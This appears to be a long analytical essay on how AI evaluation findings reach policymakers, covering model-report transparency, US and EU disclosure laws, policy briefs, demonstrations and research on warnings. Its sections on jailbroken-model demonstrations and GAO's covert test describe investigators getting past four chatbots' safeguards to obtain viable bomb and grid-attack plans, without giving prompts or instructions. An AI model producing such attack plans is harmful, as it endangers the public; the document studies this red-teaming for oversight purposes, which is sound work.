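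A report should state how long the outside experts had to test a model, which version they tested, and whether its developer paid them. An official who reads only that "independent experts found no serious risk" can't tell whether the experts had three months with a version without safeguards, or a week with the public version and a fee from its developer. The finding deserves much more weight in the first case.

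Outside evaluators can also publish their own assessments. SecureBio, which tests models for several developers, publishes one alongside the company's report when disclosure is appropriate, so that nobody takes its findings out of context.

### How published reports score

Staufer and colleagues scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025, giving each feature 0 for no information, 1 for minimal information and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Reports did fairly well on what the evaluators tested (1.25) and how (1.15), but poorly on access and resources (0.35) and on how the evaluators were chosen and paid (0.15). Only three of the 20 gave any information on selection and pay. Government institutes' reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 gave none, though their averages of 1.25 were among the highest. Google DeepMind's four documents varied widely, with averages from 0.56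 to 1.44.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three had helped write the standard, though they let the companies dispute the scores. Of the 23 criteria they counted, eight were fully met by at least one report and another eight were partly met by at least one. No report met the remaining seven, which included giving a sample question, a full account of elicitation and the evidence that would have changed the conclusion.

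Reporting on individual tests was worse than those totals suggest. The o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one test and 8 of 22 for another. The Gemini report's best result was 5 of 19. All three reports used a version of the Virology Capabilities Test, but Google's gave confidence intervals without expert scores, while the other two gave expert scores without labelled intervals. When Reed and colleagues added expert scores to Google's six results, Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. Google's report had compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not that it had reached expert level.

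These reports came out before STREAM did, and some later reporting is better. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update* states plainly that neither model it covers reaches the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement, and that OpenAI tests capabilities at maximum reasoning effort to find an upper bound. But outsiders still give the testing itself poor marks. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies on how they assess risk, rather than on how completely they report it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind got C+, and four companies failed.

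Even a clear report can measure a model against a vaguely defined limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' safety frameworks, the policies in which they set their thresholds. The median score was 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. An official learns little from being told that a model falls short of causing "severe" harm if the company has never defined "severe".

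### What developers must send to governments

Companies began publishing model reports voluntarily, but several laws now require some form of report. The three American ones apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and put heavier duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Large developers have to give an authority the following:

| Rule | What the authority receives | Status in December 2026 |
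|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | The safety framework and a report on each covered model, for the EU's AI Office | A voluntary way to comply with the AI Act, whose duties began in August 2025; the Act provides for enforcement from August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | A confidential summary of catastrophic-risk assessments covering internal use, for the Office of Emergency Services | In force since January 2026 |
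| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | A report on risks from internal use | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois's SB 315 | A confidential summary for internal use, normally every three months; later, a redacted yearly audit report | Signed in July 2026; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with audits from 2028 |

"Internal use" means the developer's own use of a model, often before release. For released models, California instead requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results and the role of any outside evaluators, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2025), so state officials can read these results at the same time as the public. The EU, by contrast, requires disclosure directly to regulators, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025).

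According to the same analysis, SB 53 accepts an existing system card if it contains the required information. A model report could apparently satisfy the law while missing most of STREAM's criteria, because a summary of results need not include a baseline or a sample question. Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, though it is unclear what would count as a violation.

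Officials could learn from the confidential summaries about models the public has not heard of. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, from the policy research institute IAPS, gives the example of Claude Mythos Preview, which was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it. A summary sent every three months could easily arrive after such an announcement. IAPS proposes a single format for the internal-use reports that California, New York and the EU require, which would at least let officials compare them.

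Illinois adds an outside check through SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July, according to Northern Public Radio's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026). The law starts on the same date as New York's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). From 2028, large developers must pay for an annual independent audit. The auditor examines whether the company complied with the law and has adequate internal controls, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The audit does not necessarily involve repeating any capability test.

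Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general will receive a redacted copy of the audit. DLA Piper (2026) finds no explicit right for any state body to see the full version, which the developer must keep for as long as it deploys a frontier model and for five years afterward. Illinois also requires the published risk summaries to be machine-readable, and Wilson Sonsini notes that California and New York do not. From 2029, the agency must make a public report to the legislature and governor each year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Until then, much of what legislators learn will depend on what companies choose to put in their public reports.

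### Reports written for governments

Few ministers will read one company's model report, and fewer will compare nine. The *International AI Safety Report* does some of that reading and comparing for them. The British government commissioned it, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and AISI houses its secretariat, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*. More than 100 experts nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations guided the 2026 edition, according to CADE's *Second International AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities*.

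A summary of a few pages has no room for the elicitation method, baseline and margin of error behind each finding, so an official checking whether a particular result is sound has to read the full chapters and often the original study.

The International AI Safety Report also makes no specific policy recommendations, as a notice for its *Second key update* (2025) states. This probably helps governments with very different policies accept the same account of the evidence, but it leaves officials to work out what to do. Readers can easily mistake the report's descriptions for recommendations. The report describes ways of managing risk, such as using several layers of protection, and IISD's headline presented these as recommended solutions.

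In PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, singles out model evaluations and capability thresholds as practical approaches and mentions "significant evidence gaps". A prepared statement is weak evidence that a minister used the report, but this one does at least include the scientists' uncertainty.

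AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* is narrower and draws on the institute's own tests. It tracks results across successive models because, according to *Frontier Lag*, AISI treats a single score as only a snapshot. Officials can see how fast an ability is growing, which a report on one model seldom shows. But the report gives less detail about how each test worked, and AISI withholds the details of its high-risk tasks. STREAM accepts a sample question with the dangerous parts redacted, and including a few of these would give officials a better idea of how hard the tasks are.

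### One page and one minute

A policymaker may have about a minute to read a one-page brief, according to Wei, whose talk on evaluations for policymakers used slides by a RAND colleague, Ella Guest. RAND advises evaluators to choose, before testing, a capability that officials care about and can act on, even if it is not the most worrying one in isolation. Evaluators might connect it to an existing instrument, such as export controls or the Biological Weapons Convention, or to a promising new measure.

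Evaluators who took this advice too far would neglect dangers that no agency is yet responsible for. It makes more sense as a way to choose which finding to present first than which dangers to study.

Wei also wants the brief to tie the number to a concrete risk model and then list the available measures. The measures should match the risk model. For example, if an AI model helps people plan an experiment but they still have to buy DNA, an official can act on the supply of DNA. If the brief only recommended "strengthening AI safety", the official would have to identify that step alone.

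A brief can keep a series of small increases from hiding a large one by comparing every model with a fixed baseline, such as people without AI, as well as with its predecessor. Suppose that 4% of novices can complete a task without AI, and that each of five successive models raises the success rate by a fifth. The first model raises it only to 4.8%, and no later model looks much more dangerous than the one before. After the fifth, the rate is about 10%, two and a half times the original. Wei calls this the boiling frog problem, and McCaslin and colleagues warn of the same effect when developers compare a new model only with other models.

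Wei bases this advice on experience rather than experiments on officials, and offers no evidence that such briefs change decisions. The advice's main merit is that it helps a reader tell what the finding is for.

### A brief of about 100 words

A summary of o3's results on the Virology Capabilities Test would give a different impression depending on which question format it used. OpenAI's report used an easier format with one correct answer per question, and both o3 and the earlier o1 scored 59%. SecureBio later tested both models in its recommended format, which requires a model to find every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most public multiple-choice tests in this area had become too easy to separate the best models, so this test was a good choice for a brief.

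An adviser writing in July 2025 might have produced this:

> OpenAI's o3 scored 59% on VCT (single-select), the same as o1, so biological capability has plateaued. But o3 outperforms 94% of expert virologists in the multiple-response condition. Experts say AI at this level makes a pandemic five times as likely. We cannot rule out that o3 would give novices serious uplift. Policymakers should monitor developments and consider safeguards.

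Every number in it has a source, yet a minister could come away thinking either that nothing had changed or that a pandemic was on the way. A better version would be:

> OpenAI's o3 answers questions about failed virus experiments better than most virologists. It got 44% right, against 22% for virologists and 35% for o1, an earlier model. This written test does not show that o3 can help an untrained person make a virus, and the results of a laboratory trial have not yet been published. Surveyed experts put the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic killing over 100,000 people at 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI reached this level. We have low confidence in those figures, which are opinions. Ministers could now require DNA suppliers to screen orders, and should revisit this advice when the trial results are published.

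I removed the 59% figure because the tie probably reflected the easier format, in which o3 may have had little room to improve. A reader with only a minute does not need both versions of the test, and "plateaued" was wrong. I also replaced the test's initials and the names of its formats with a description of the questions.

Comparing o3's score with the virologists' measures it against a fixed baseline, and comparing it with o1's shows how much models have recently changed. The claim that o3 "outperforms 94% of expert virologists" was accurate, but the scores also let a minister see that o3 still got more than half the questions wrong.

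The new version replaces "five times as likely" with two yearly probabilities, defines the disaster, and states the low confidence in a separate sentence. "We cannot rule out" gave an official very little to act on, so the new version identifies the missing evidence, and the official can ask when the trial will finish.

The report recommends DNA screening rather than "appropriate safeguards" because screening is a specific rule that the minister can ask officials to draft. Following advice to "monitor developments closely" would be hard to distinguish from doing nothing.

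The better brief still leaves out the margin of error and the elicitation, so it should link to the full results. It also went out of date quickly. By early 2026, an adviser would have had to remove the 1.5% figure, which the later survey did not reproduce, and add the laboratory trial's result, with a warning that the trial was small.

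## Live demonstrations, covert tests and exercises

Legislators who read a brief have to trust someone else's account of what a model did. At a demonstration, they can watch the model do it or type the questions themselves. This makes a demonstration good evidence that a model can do something at all. But a committee that watches a model break into a computer doesn't learn how often the model would succeed, whether an amateur could get the same result, or how far the amateur would get with only a search engine.

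Presenters also choose what to show. Suppose a model succeeds in 5% of attempts. A presenter who tries 20 times before the meeting has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of getting at least one success to show, and after 60 tries the chance is 95%. An audience that sees only the success can't tell this model from one that succeeds every time. This can happen without any intent to mislead, since most presenters would leave out the failures to save the audience's time.

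### Demonstrations for American officials

Rocco Casagrande, a biochemist and former United Nations weapons inspector, took a small black box to a White House briefing. According to Bloomberg Law's *AI-Made Bioweapons Are Washington’s Latest Security Obsession* (2024), it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a pandemic if assembled correctly, and an AI chatbot had supplied the recipe.

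The test tubes made the danger more tangible than a chat transcript could. However, most of the difficulty may lie in assembling the ingredients correctly. Few novices in the 2025 laboratory trial completed its core tasks, with or without AI. Casagrande was also an expert who could presumably tell a good recipe from a bad one, so officials could not tell from the box whether someone without his training would have chosen the right ingredients.

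CivAI, a non-profit founded in 2023, specializes in AI demonstrations. Its co-founder Lucas Hansen built an app that got popular AI models to produce what looked like step-by-step instructions for making poliovirus and anthrax. Officials in Washington saw the app in private, according to TIME's *The AI Safety Demo That Caused Alarm in Washington*. CivAI has given more than 100 briefings on subjects from elections to biological risks. Its audiences have included staff of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, police from the Washington area and a working group of state legislators, according to Pluribus News' *AI safety nonprofit demos dangers for lawmakers*. CivAI's founders have also testified before a Texas House committee on AI.

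CivAI describes its evidence as "simple, intuitive, and incontrovertible because users can interact with it firsthand". "Incontrovertible" is too strong for biology. A legislator who uses the app can confirm that a model produced instructions, but only a specialist can judge whether they would work. TIME wrote that the demonstration "appears to show" detailed bioweapon instructions. Hansen told States Newsroom that CivAI keeps a biological demonstration private to avoid inspiring anyone to misuse AI. This is a sensible precaution, but it means few outside scientists can check the instructions. CivAI could show them to an independent virologist and give each audience the virologist's written opinion, much as McCaslin and colleagues recommend for hazardous details in model reports.

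Audiences can judge some other dangers for themselves. On 24 February 2025 the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, held an exhibition in the Rayburn House Office Building, where research teams gave live demonstrations and answered questions. Its announcement, *CAIP Showcases Advanced AI Risks to Congress in First-of-its-Kind Tech Exhibition*, called the event "unprecedented". One exhibitor, MIT AI Alignment, had built a system that collects public information about businesses, telephones them automatically and converses in a synthetic voice. Any congressional aide can hear whether a voice passes for human, but would still need to ask how many calls the system could make, and at what cost, before a telephone company noticed.

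On 22 April 2026, members of the House of Representatives tried "jailbroken" AI models, whose built-in safeguards have been removed. The House Homeland Security Committee organised the closed session with a Department of Homeland Security research centre that studies how terrorists adopt new technology. All House members could attend. According to Nickel, in *House lawmakers get a chilling demo of ‘jailbroken’ AI*, researchers showed how such models could help someone build a bomb, plan a terrorist attack or launch a cyberattack. The centre also reported that extremists increasingly use such models. This finding is more useful to a legislator than the demonstration, because a risk estimate needs to include how many people would try to carry out such attacks.

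The committee reposted the article two days later. *House Lawmakers Get a Chilling Demo of 'Jailbroken' AI* (House Committee on Homeland Security, 2026) describes the session as bipartisan, but the line under the headline credits "House Republicans" with seeing inside the adversary's playbook. "Chilling" describes how the members felt, but it would be more informative to know whether any of them changed their minds about a bill.

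By 28 April, OpenAI and Anthropic had also briefed the same committee's staff on their new models capable of hacking and what the models meant for essential services with little money for security, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026).

Outsiders cannot check a participant's account of a private test or briefing. At a Senate hearing on 11 June, Senator Mark Warner said that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems, not in weeks but in hours" during a test. He attributed this to the head of the National Security Agency. An anonymous official then gave the Associated Press a weaker account (Finley, 2026, *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*). The official said that the model had found certain vulnerabilities within hours, but that this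 did not mean it could exploit them in that time.

The difference matters because someone can find a way into a system without using it. The agency and Anthropic declined to comment, and the public still can't tell which account was more accurate. Warner's account also included no comparison with other tools. In a letter quoted in the same Associated Press story, more than 100 security specialists described Anthropic's Mythos models as "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good". The specialists were asking the government to lift restrictions on the models, and many of them regularly used other AI models for security work, so they had both an interest in the outcome and relevant experience.

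### The Government Accountability Office's covert test

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, ran a more systematic test in spring 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan had asked it to examine how people could use commercial AI for malicious purposes. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence: Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) is dated 16 October and came out on 18 November.

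GAO picked the four most-used AI platforms in the United States: ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. It randomly assigned two of them to a scenario in which an attacker wants to cause mass casualties with a homemade bomb, and two to an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. Investigators tested each platform once. They labelled the platforms A to D and did not disclose which was which.

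The companies did not know about the tests. According to *AI Safety Can Be Lied To* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on the full report, investigators used ordinary subscriber accounts and posed as people with limited knowledge of AI. They started with free accounts and later paid for three of the services for higher usage limits. They planned to stop each test as soon as they had information that might work, and to give up after 24 working hours if they had none.

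All four platforms produced such information in less than 12 hours:

| Platform | Method | Target | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific hotel | Exact date and time |
| B | Bomb in a vehicle | A specific convention centre | Exact date and time |
| C | Drone attack on the grid | Specific substations | None |
| D | Firearms attack on the grid | Specific substations | Season of the year |

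Every platform's safeguards responded at some point, for example by refusing a request, removing information or suspending an account. The investigators got past them each time using what GAO calls common techniques. One company suspended the covert account after the testing had ended.

GAO then checked the plans with the commander of a city bomb squad and a specialist from an association of electricity companies. Investigators also visited suggested locations and found and photographed suggested materials. The experts confirmed that the explosives would detonate and that the grid attacks would have an effect, GAO's Kevin Walsh said in an interview described in FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). The site visits also showed that one plan had roads in the wrong places and another overlooked high walls that would have made the targets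 hard to see, according to Mascaro (2026), in *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*.

GAO called the plans "viable", meaning that a person could probably carry them out. It did not build a device, and safety and time constraints kept it from verifying every step. Whether an attack would succeed also depends on factors such as the police and the weather, so the finding does not show that the plans would have worked. GAO's conclusion encourages that reading, however, by stating that if investigators had carried out the plans, they "could have caused grave harm".

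GAO withheld its prompts and the attack instructions, and it redacted other details. These omissions matter very little to officials, who don't need bomb-making instructions to decide whether the companies' safeguards are adequate. The missing platform names are a bigger problem, because without them a regulator can't tell which company to call first.

### What the companies objected to

The companies' replies were mostly mild. All four said they had improved their products since the spring, and Google pointed out that GAO had tested earlier models. That is a fair objection to any claim about today's products, and GAO could settle it by repeating the tests on current models with the same undisclosed prompts.

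Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content from an AI system, but wrote that it could not verify GAO's findings. GAO did share its findings with companies that asked, according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026). Anthropic also disputed the comparison between models. Anthropic is right that the test can't rank them, because each was tested on only one scenario, and a model that helped with the drone attack scenario might have refused questions about bombs.

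OpenAI and GAO disagreed over how to count failures. According to Brinsa, OpenAI reviewed 325 of ChatGPT's responses to the investigators and found that three, or 0.9%, fell short of its current policy. GAO instead judged the information as a whole and recorded a failure.

Both counts can be right. If each response independently had a 0.9% chance of being bad, someone who collected 325 responses would have a 95% chance of getting at least one bad one. Responses in a conversation are not independent, and a single bad response may not amount to a plan. Still, an attacker cares about the result of the whole project, so a company that reports only its refusal rate leaves out the number an official most needs. When one company explained that a third of the responses to more than 300 prompts had been refusals and another third had redirected the user to something less harmful, Walsh likewise replied,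 "We got the nefarious information that we were after."

GAO's test showed convincingly that all four sets of safeguards could fail, but it showed much less about how often they do, because GAO made only one attempt on each platform. One success in one attempt is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 2.5% to 100%, using a 95% interval. Pooling all four attempts raises the lower limit to about 40%, but that assumes the four platforms and two scenarios were equally difficult.

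Posing as novices changed what the companies could see about their customer, but the investigators still had a professional's persistence and sense of which answers were useful. GAO acknowledges that a user's experience could affect how long the work takes.

Even so, the covert method has a large advantage over tests such as Zero Energy, for which AISI switched the safeguards off. GAO tested products anyone could buy, with their safeguards on, and the companies had no chance to prepare.

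### The missing baseline

In its summary, GAO concedes that the information "wasn't new" but says the platforms assembled it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. The finding is therefore about speed, and it depends on how long the same work takes without AI.

GAO's outline of its method covers tests of the four platforms, expert interviews and site checks, but doesn't mention a comparison team that tried to write the same plans with a search engine. "Weeks or months" may be a good expert estimate, but it is much weaker evidence than the 12 hours, which investigators timed. In RAND's 2024 trial, a language model did not significantly improve teams' plans for biological attacks, which is some reason for caution. That result can't substitute for a search-engine comparison, though, because bombs and substations differ from viruses and the models have improved enormously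 since then.

GAO could have added a baseline at little expense by giving four other teams the same goals, a search engine and the same limit of 24 working hours. If all four teams with AI had succeeded and all four without it had failed, the probability of a result this lopsided under random assignment, assuming AI made no difference, would have been 2 in 70, or about 3%. There are 70 ways to choose which four of eight teams succeed, and two of them are this lopsided. If just one of the search-engine teams had also succeeded, the probability would have risen to about 14%, too high for GAO to rule out chance. A trial this small can detect only a very large effect, such as cutting the work from months to hours.

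The baseline also affects what a government should do. If an ordinary person could have written the same plans in two days with a search engine, stricter safeguards on chatbots would delay an attacker only slightly, and money would probably be better spent on protecting substations. If the work takes months without AI, the safeguards matter much more, because many would-be attackers give up on a project that long.

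Hassan's statement, quoted by FedScoop, did not address these questions. The senator warned that AI could give a terrorist "a concrete playbook" for a deadly attack in under 12 hours, and said the threat was "no longer theoretical". The second claim has better support outside GAO's test. According to ABC News, authorities say gunmen in Florida and Canada used AI to plan mass shootings, and Anthropic disclosed in September that users in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model. These cases show that violent people use AI, but not that it made their attacks deadlier.

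Hassan, who will chair the Senate Homeland Security Committee from January 2027, announced that one of its first hearings would cover AI risks. The covert test therefore had a quick effect on the committee's agenda, but it is too early to know whether it will improve any decision. Within a day of the release, FedScoop wrongly reported that both grid plans involved drones, when one of them involved firearms.

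### Tabletop exercises

In a tabletop exercise, participants rehearse their response to an emergency. They are usually the people who would have to deal with a real one. An organiser reveals a fictional crisis in stages, and the participants decide what to do at each one. Afterwards they discuss what went wrong. Governments have long used these exercises to prepare for pandemics.

An exercise can reveal problems that no capability test would find. For example, two agencies may each believe that the other will warn hospitals, or a minister may discover that no law allows the action everyone was relying on. But an exercise provides no evidence that the crisis is likely, because the scenario is invented. Participants who spend an afternoon responding to a fictional AI-enabled epidemic may come away thinking the danger is much greater, even though they have been given no new reason to think so.

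An organiser can reduce this problem by starting from a real finding. For instance, officials could receive the joint UK and US assessment of Kimi K3 and learn that anyone will soon be able to download the model. They would then have to decide who warns small hospitals and what the hospitals should do first. Everything up to the first decision would be true, so the organiser would have to invent less of the scenario.

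To find out whether an exercise helps, organisers could ask participants privately, before and after, how likely they think the danger is and what they would do about it. A randomly chosen group of officials could instead read a two-page brief with the same facts. A few months later, the organisers could check who in each group remembered the facts and who had acted on them. Greater concern would not by itself count as success. An official whose estimate of the annual chance of a major human-caused epidemic rose from 0.1% to 0.5% would have moved closer to the surveyed experts, but one whose estimate rose to 20% would have ended up further from them than before.

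### Arguments for and against vivid demonstrations

The best argument for demonstrations is that officials can dismiss a danger they have never seen. Forecasters and the public have mostly underestimated AI progress, and a person who last used a chatbot in 2024 will have a badly outdated idea of what models can do. An hour with a current model can correct that faster than a long report. Legislators who can type their own questions also depend less on the presenter's choice of examples.

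A demonstration can also establish a fact that a company would prefer to keep vague. A single clear failure refutes a claim that safeguards always work. In the interview that FedScoop describes, Walsh argued that GAO's results show that the companies do not fully control their own products.

Critics have good reason to worry that demonstrations can cause alarm out of proportion to the risk. Watching a model explain how to build a bomb is equally frightening whether the chance of an attack is one in ten or one in a million. Research on how vivid cases affect judgement is relevant here, but even a calm official cannot tell from the demonstration how likely an attack is.

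Suppose a legislator thinks there is a 30% chance that a model gives terrorists serious help. The legislator then sees it produce an impressive set of instructions. If the model does give serious help, the chance of seeing such instructions is perhaps 90%. But if it doesn't, the chance might still be 80%, because a model can easily produce convincing text that is wrong or freely available online, and the legislator can't tell the difference. By Bayes' rule, the new estimate is:

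(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8) ≈ 33%

The demonstration, however frightening, should have raised the legislator's estimate by only three percentage points. Suppose the presenter instead shows a fair comparison in which people with the model finish a task and people with a search engine don't. If that result has a 60% chance of occurring when the model gives serious help and a 10% chance when it doesn't, the legislator's estimate that the model gives serious help should rise from 30% to 72%. These probabilities are invented, but they illustrate why a dull comparison can be much better evidence than a shocking transcript.

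This objection applies less to hacking. When a model takes over a computer in front of an audience, they don't need to judge whether its instructions would work. But they may still misjudge how difficult the attack was, because breaking into an old, unprotected machine can look as impressive as breaking into a bank.

### Rules for a fair demonstration

Presenters can meet most of these objections by adding a little information. They should show what the same people could do without the model, and state how many attempts they made and how many failed. They should describe the money, time and skill involved, including their own. And they should name something the audience could do about the danger. GAO's test meets these rules only in part:

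| Rule | What GAO provided | What would complete it |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | An estimate of weeks or months without AI | Teams with a search engine and the same time limit |
| Failure rate | Success on all four platforms, one test each | Several tests of each platform in both scenarios |
| Cost and skill | Under 12 hours each, ordinary accounts, common techniques | The same test with real novices |
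| Remedy | A warning that misuse is a growing risk | A specific measure, and a repeat test to see if it worked |

In December 2024, GAO criticised the Department of Homeland Security because its guidance on AI risks to essential services did not have agencies fully measure how much harm an attack could cause or how likely one was. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that agencies need this information to address the risks. GAO's covert test provides neither figure. It was a test of safeguards, and GAO never presented it as a risk assessment, but a senator who cites it as proof that a major attack is certain is using it as one.

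Presenters seem most likely to skip the rule about offering a remedy, perhaps because it is the least dramatic. The remedy also has to fit the demonstration. The House members who tried jailbroken models could not fix the problem by asking companies for stronger refusals, because these models had no safeguards left to strengthen. They would have to consider measures that work whatever the model does, such as controls on explosive ingredients.

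A presenter who wanted to show a committee Kimi K3's attack on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, might introduce it like this:

> We will show you recordings of the one attempt in ten that succeeded and of one that failed. The best American models succeed six or seven times in ten, and a human expert would need about 20 hours to do the same task. This network was deliberately built with a way in and nobody was defending it, so the result applies to small, poorly protected organisations and not to a bank. Anyone will soon be able to download this model. You could pay for basic security checks at small hospitals before that happens.

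That takes less than a minute to read aloud. The recording is necessary because a model with a 10% success rate would probably fail in front of the committee. Three live attempts would have only a 27% chance of producing at least one success, and members who watched all three fail might conclude that they had nothing to worry about.

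## How decision makers respond to warnings

A committee can watch a fair demonstration, understand the danger, and still do nothing about it. Scholars studied this problem long before AI, mostly in cases of war. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), the historian Roberta Wohlstetter examined why Japan's attack in December 1941 surprised American commanders, even though their government was reading some of Japan's coded messages. Signs of an attack were mixed in with many irrelevant or misleading ones, which Wohlstetter called noise, and the two were much easier to tell apart afterwards.

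Ten days before the attack on Pearl Harbor, officials in Washington told the army's commander in Hawaii, Walter Short, that hostile action was possible at any moment. Short took the main threat to be sabotage, and the army parked its aircraft close together so that guards could watch them. This made the aircraft an easier target from the air. Short reported the precautions against sabotage to Washington, and nobody there replied that they were the wrong ones.

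*Recasting the Warning-Response Problem* (Meyer, Otto and colleagues, 2010) treats a warning as an attempt to persuade. Officials can act on a warning only if they receive it, believe it, give it priority over their other work and have an action available that fits the danger. Short received the warning, believed it and acted at once, but his action didn't fit the danger. The message had not mentioned an air raid, which few people in Washington expected.

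Clearer wording mainly helps officials to receive and believe a warning. As an invented example, suppose officials receive 90% of warnings, believe 90% of those, have a suitable action for 90% of the ones they believe, and give priority to only 10% of the ones they could act on. About 7% of warnings then lead to action. If better communication made officials receive and believe every warning, the figure would rise only to 9%. How much clearer wording helps therefore depends on which condition usually fails.

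### Experiments on officials

Most research on responses to warnings uses students or members of the public, but at least three teams have run experiments on officials. Daniel Schiff and Kaylyn Jackson Schiff emailed US state legislators about AI policy, and summarise the results in LSE's *In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (2024). Hjort, Moreira and colleagues worked with Brazilian mayors for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Vivalt and Coville recruited government staff, aid workers and researchers, mostly through two development banks, for *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?* (2023).

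| Experiment | Sample | Treatment | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schiff and Schiff | More than 7,300 state legislative offices | An email with a story, expert information or only the sender's background | Stories and expert information did about equally well, each raising engagement by roughly 30% |
| Hjort and colleagues, on beliefs | 764 officials, mostly mayors, from 579 municipalities | The result of one study of an early-childhood programme | Beliefs moved towards the result on average; about a quarter of officials didn't change theirs |
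| Hjort and colleagues, on policy | 1,818 mayors | An invitation to a 45-minute session on tax reminder letters | Attending raised use of the letters by 10 percentage points, from 32% |
| Vivalt and Coville | 400 people, 21% of them policymakers | Invented study results with narrow, wide or no confidence intervals | People responded more to good news and paid too little attention to the intervals |

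Only the email experiment was about AI. Schiff and Schiff measured engagement by whether anyone in an office clicked a link, or registered for or attended a webinar. A click shows interest rather than persuasion, and it may have come from an aide, so the result doesn't support LSE's summary that the stories were "just as persuasive as expert information". It does suggest that an evaluator can open a message with a true story without losing readers, and that expert information doesn't put them off.

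The Brazilian policy experiment measured whether officials adopted a policy after seeing evidence for it. At a convention, a presenter described trials in which reminder letters had led more people to pay their taxes, and gave each mayor a printed brief. Researchers asked municipal staff 15 to 24 months later whether they were sending such letters. Only 38% of the invited mayors had attended, so inviting 100 mayors would lead about four more municipalities to adopt the policy, which is a good result for a 45-minute session.

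Conditions favoured adoption, however. The letters were cheap and simple, mayors had considerable power to act alone, and an organisation they knew had arranged the session. Few AI findings have a remedy that easy to adopt. Hjort and colleagues also acknowledge that the session may have worked partly by reminding mayors about unpaid taxes. But a general reminder might also have increased the use of financial incentives for taxpayers, and the session didn't.

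Vivalt and Coville compared people's reactions with Bayes' rule, which gives more weight to precise evidence:

new estimate = old estimate + k × (result − old estimate)

k = s² / (s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the person's original belief and e is the standard error of the new result. Suppose an official expects an AI model to raise novices' success rate by 2 percentage points, with s = 2, and a trial then finds a rise of 10 points. If the trial is small, with e = 6, then k is 0.1 and the official should now expect a rise of 2.8 points. If the trial is large, with e = 1, then k is 0.8 and the new estimate should be 8.4 points. An official who ignored precision might settle on 6 points in both cases, and so be too alarmed after the small trial and not alarmed enough after the large one.

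Overconfidence also reduces the effect of good evidence. If the official had started with a standard deviation of 1, the large trial would have moved the estimate only to 6. The policymakers in the experiment were more certain of their original beliefs than the researchers were, although they knew less about the programmes. After seeing new results, participants as a whole were also too certain, giving 95% ranges that were 31% narrower than Bayes' rule implied.

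People took more account of precision when they saw sample sizes than when they saw the equivalent confidence intervals. The Brazilian officials also gave more weight to larger studies, though probably still too little. A brief on the 2025 laboratory trial could therefore start by reporting that 4 of 77 novices succeeded with AI and 5 of 76 succeeded without it. An official can see at once that nine successes provide limited evidence, which is harder to see from a confidence interval.

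Vivalt and Coville found that people responded more strongly to results that were better than they expected, but Hjort and colleagues found no such difference among Brazilian officials, so it is too early to assume that ministers discount bad news about AI. Both teams also studied programmes meant to help people, and officials may react differently to a threat.

Some evidence suggests that studies of the public apply to officials too. *The Democratic Dilemma among Elites* compared legislators' beliefs about what policy proposals would cost with the public's. Legislators' beliefs were inaccurate and biased, but became more accurate when they received expert research. Legislators largely resembled the public in what they knew and how they learned. It is therefore reasonable to use findings about the public where nobody has tested officials, though results about policy costs may not hold for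 threats such as bioweapons.

### Near misses

A near miss is an event that could easily have ended in disaster but, by luck, did not. In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk* (Dillon and Tinsley, 2008), students, NASA employees and NASA contractors rated a project manager whose decisions led to a success, a near miss or a failure. They rated the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, though only luck had prevented a failure.

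In further studies, people who knew about a near miss chose riskier options than people who did not. They felt safer, but had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the chance of failure. Repeating the probability to such people may therefore do little good, because they may already accept it.

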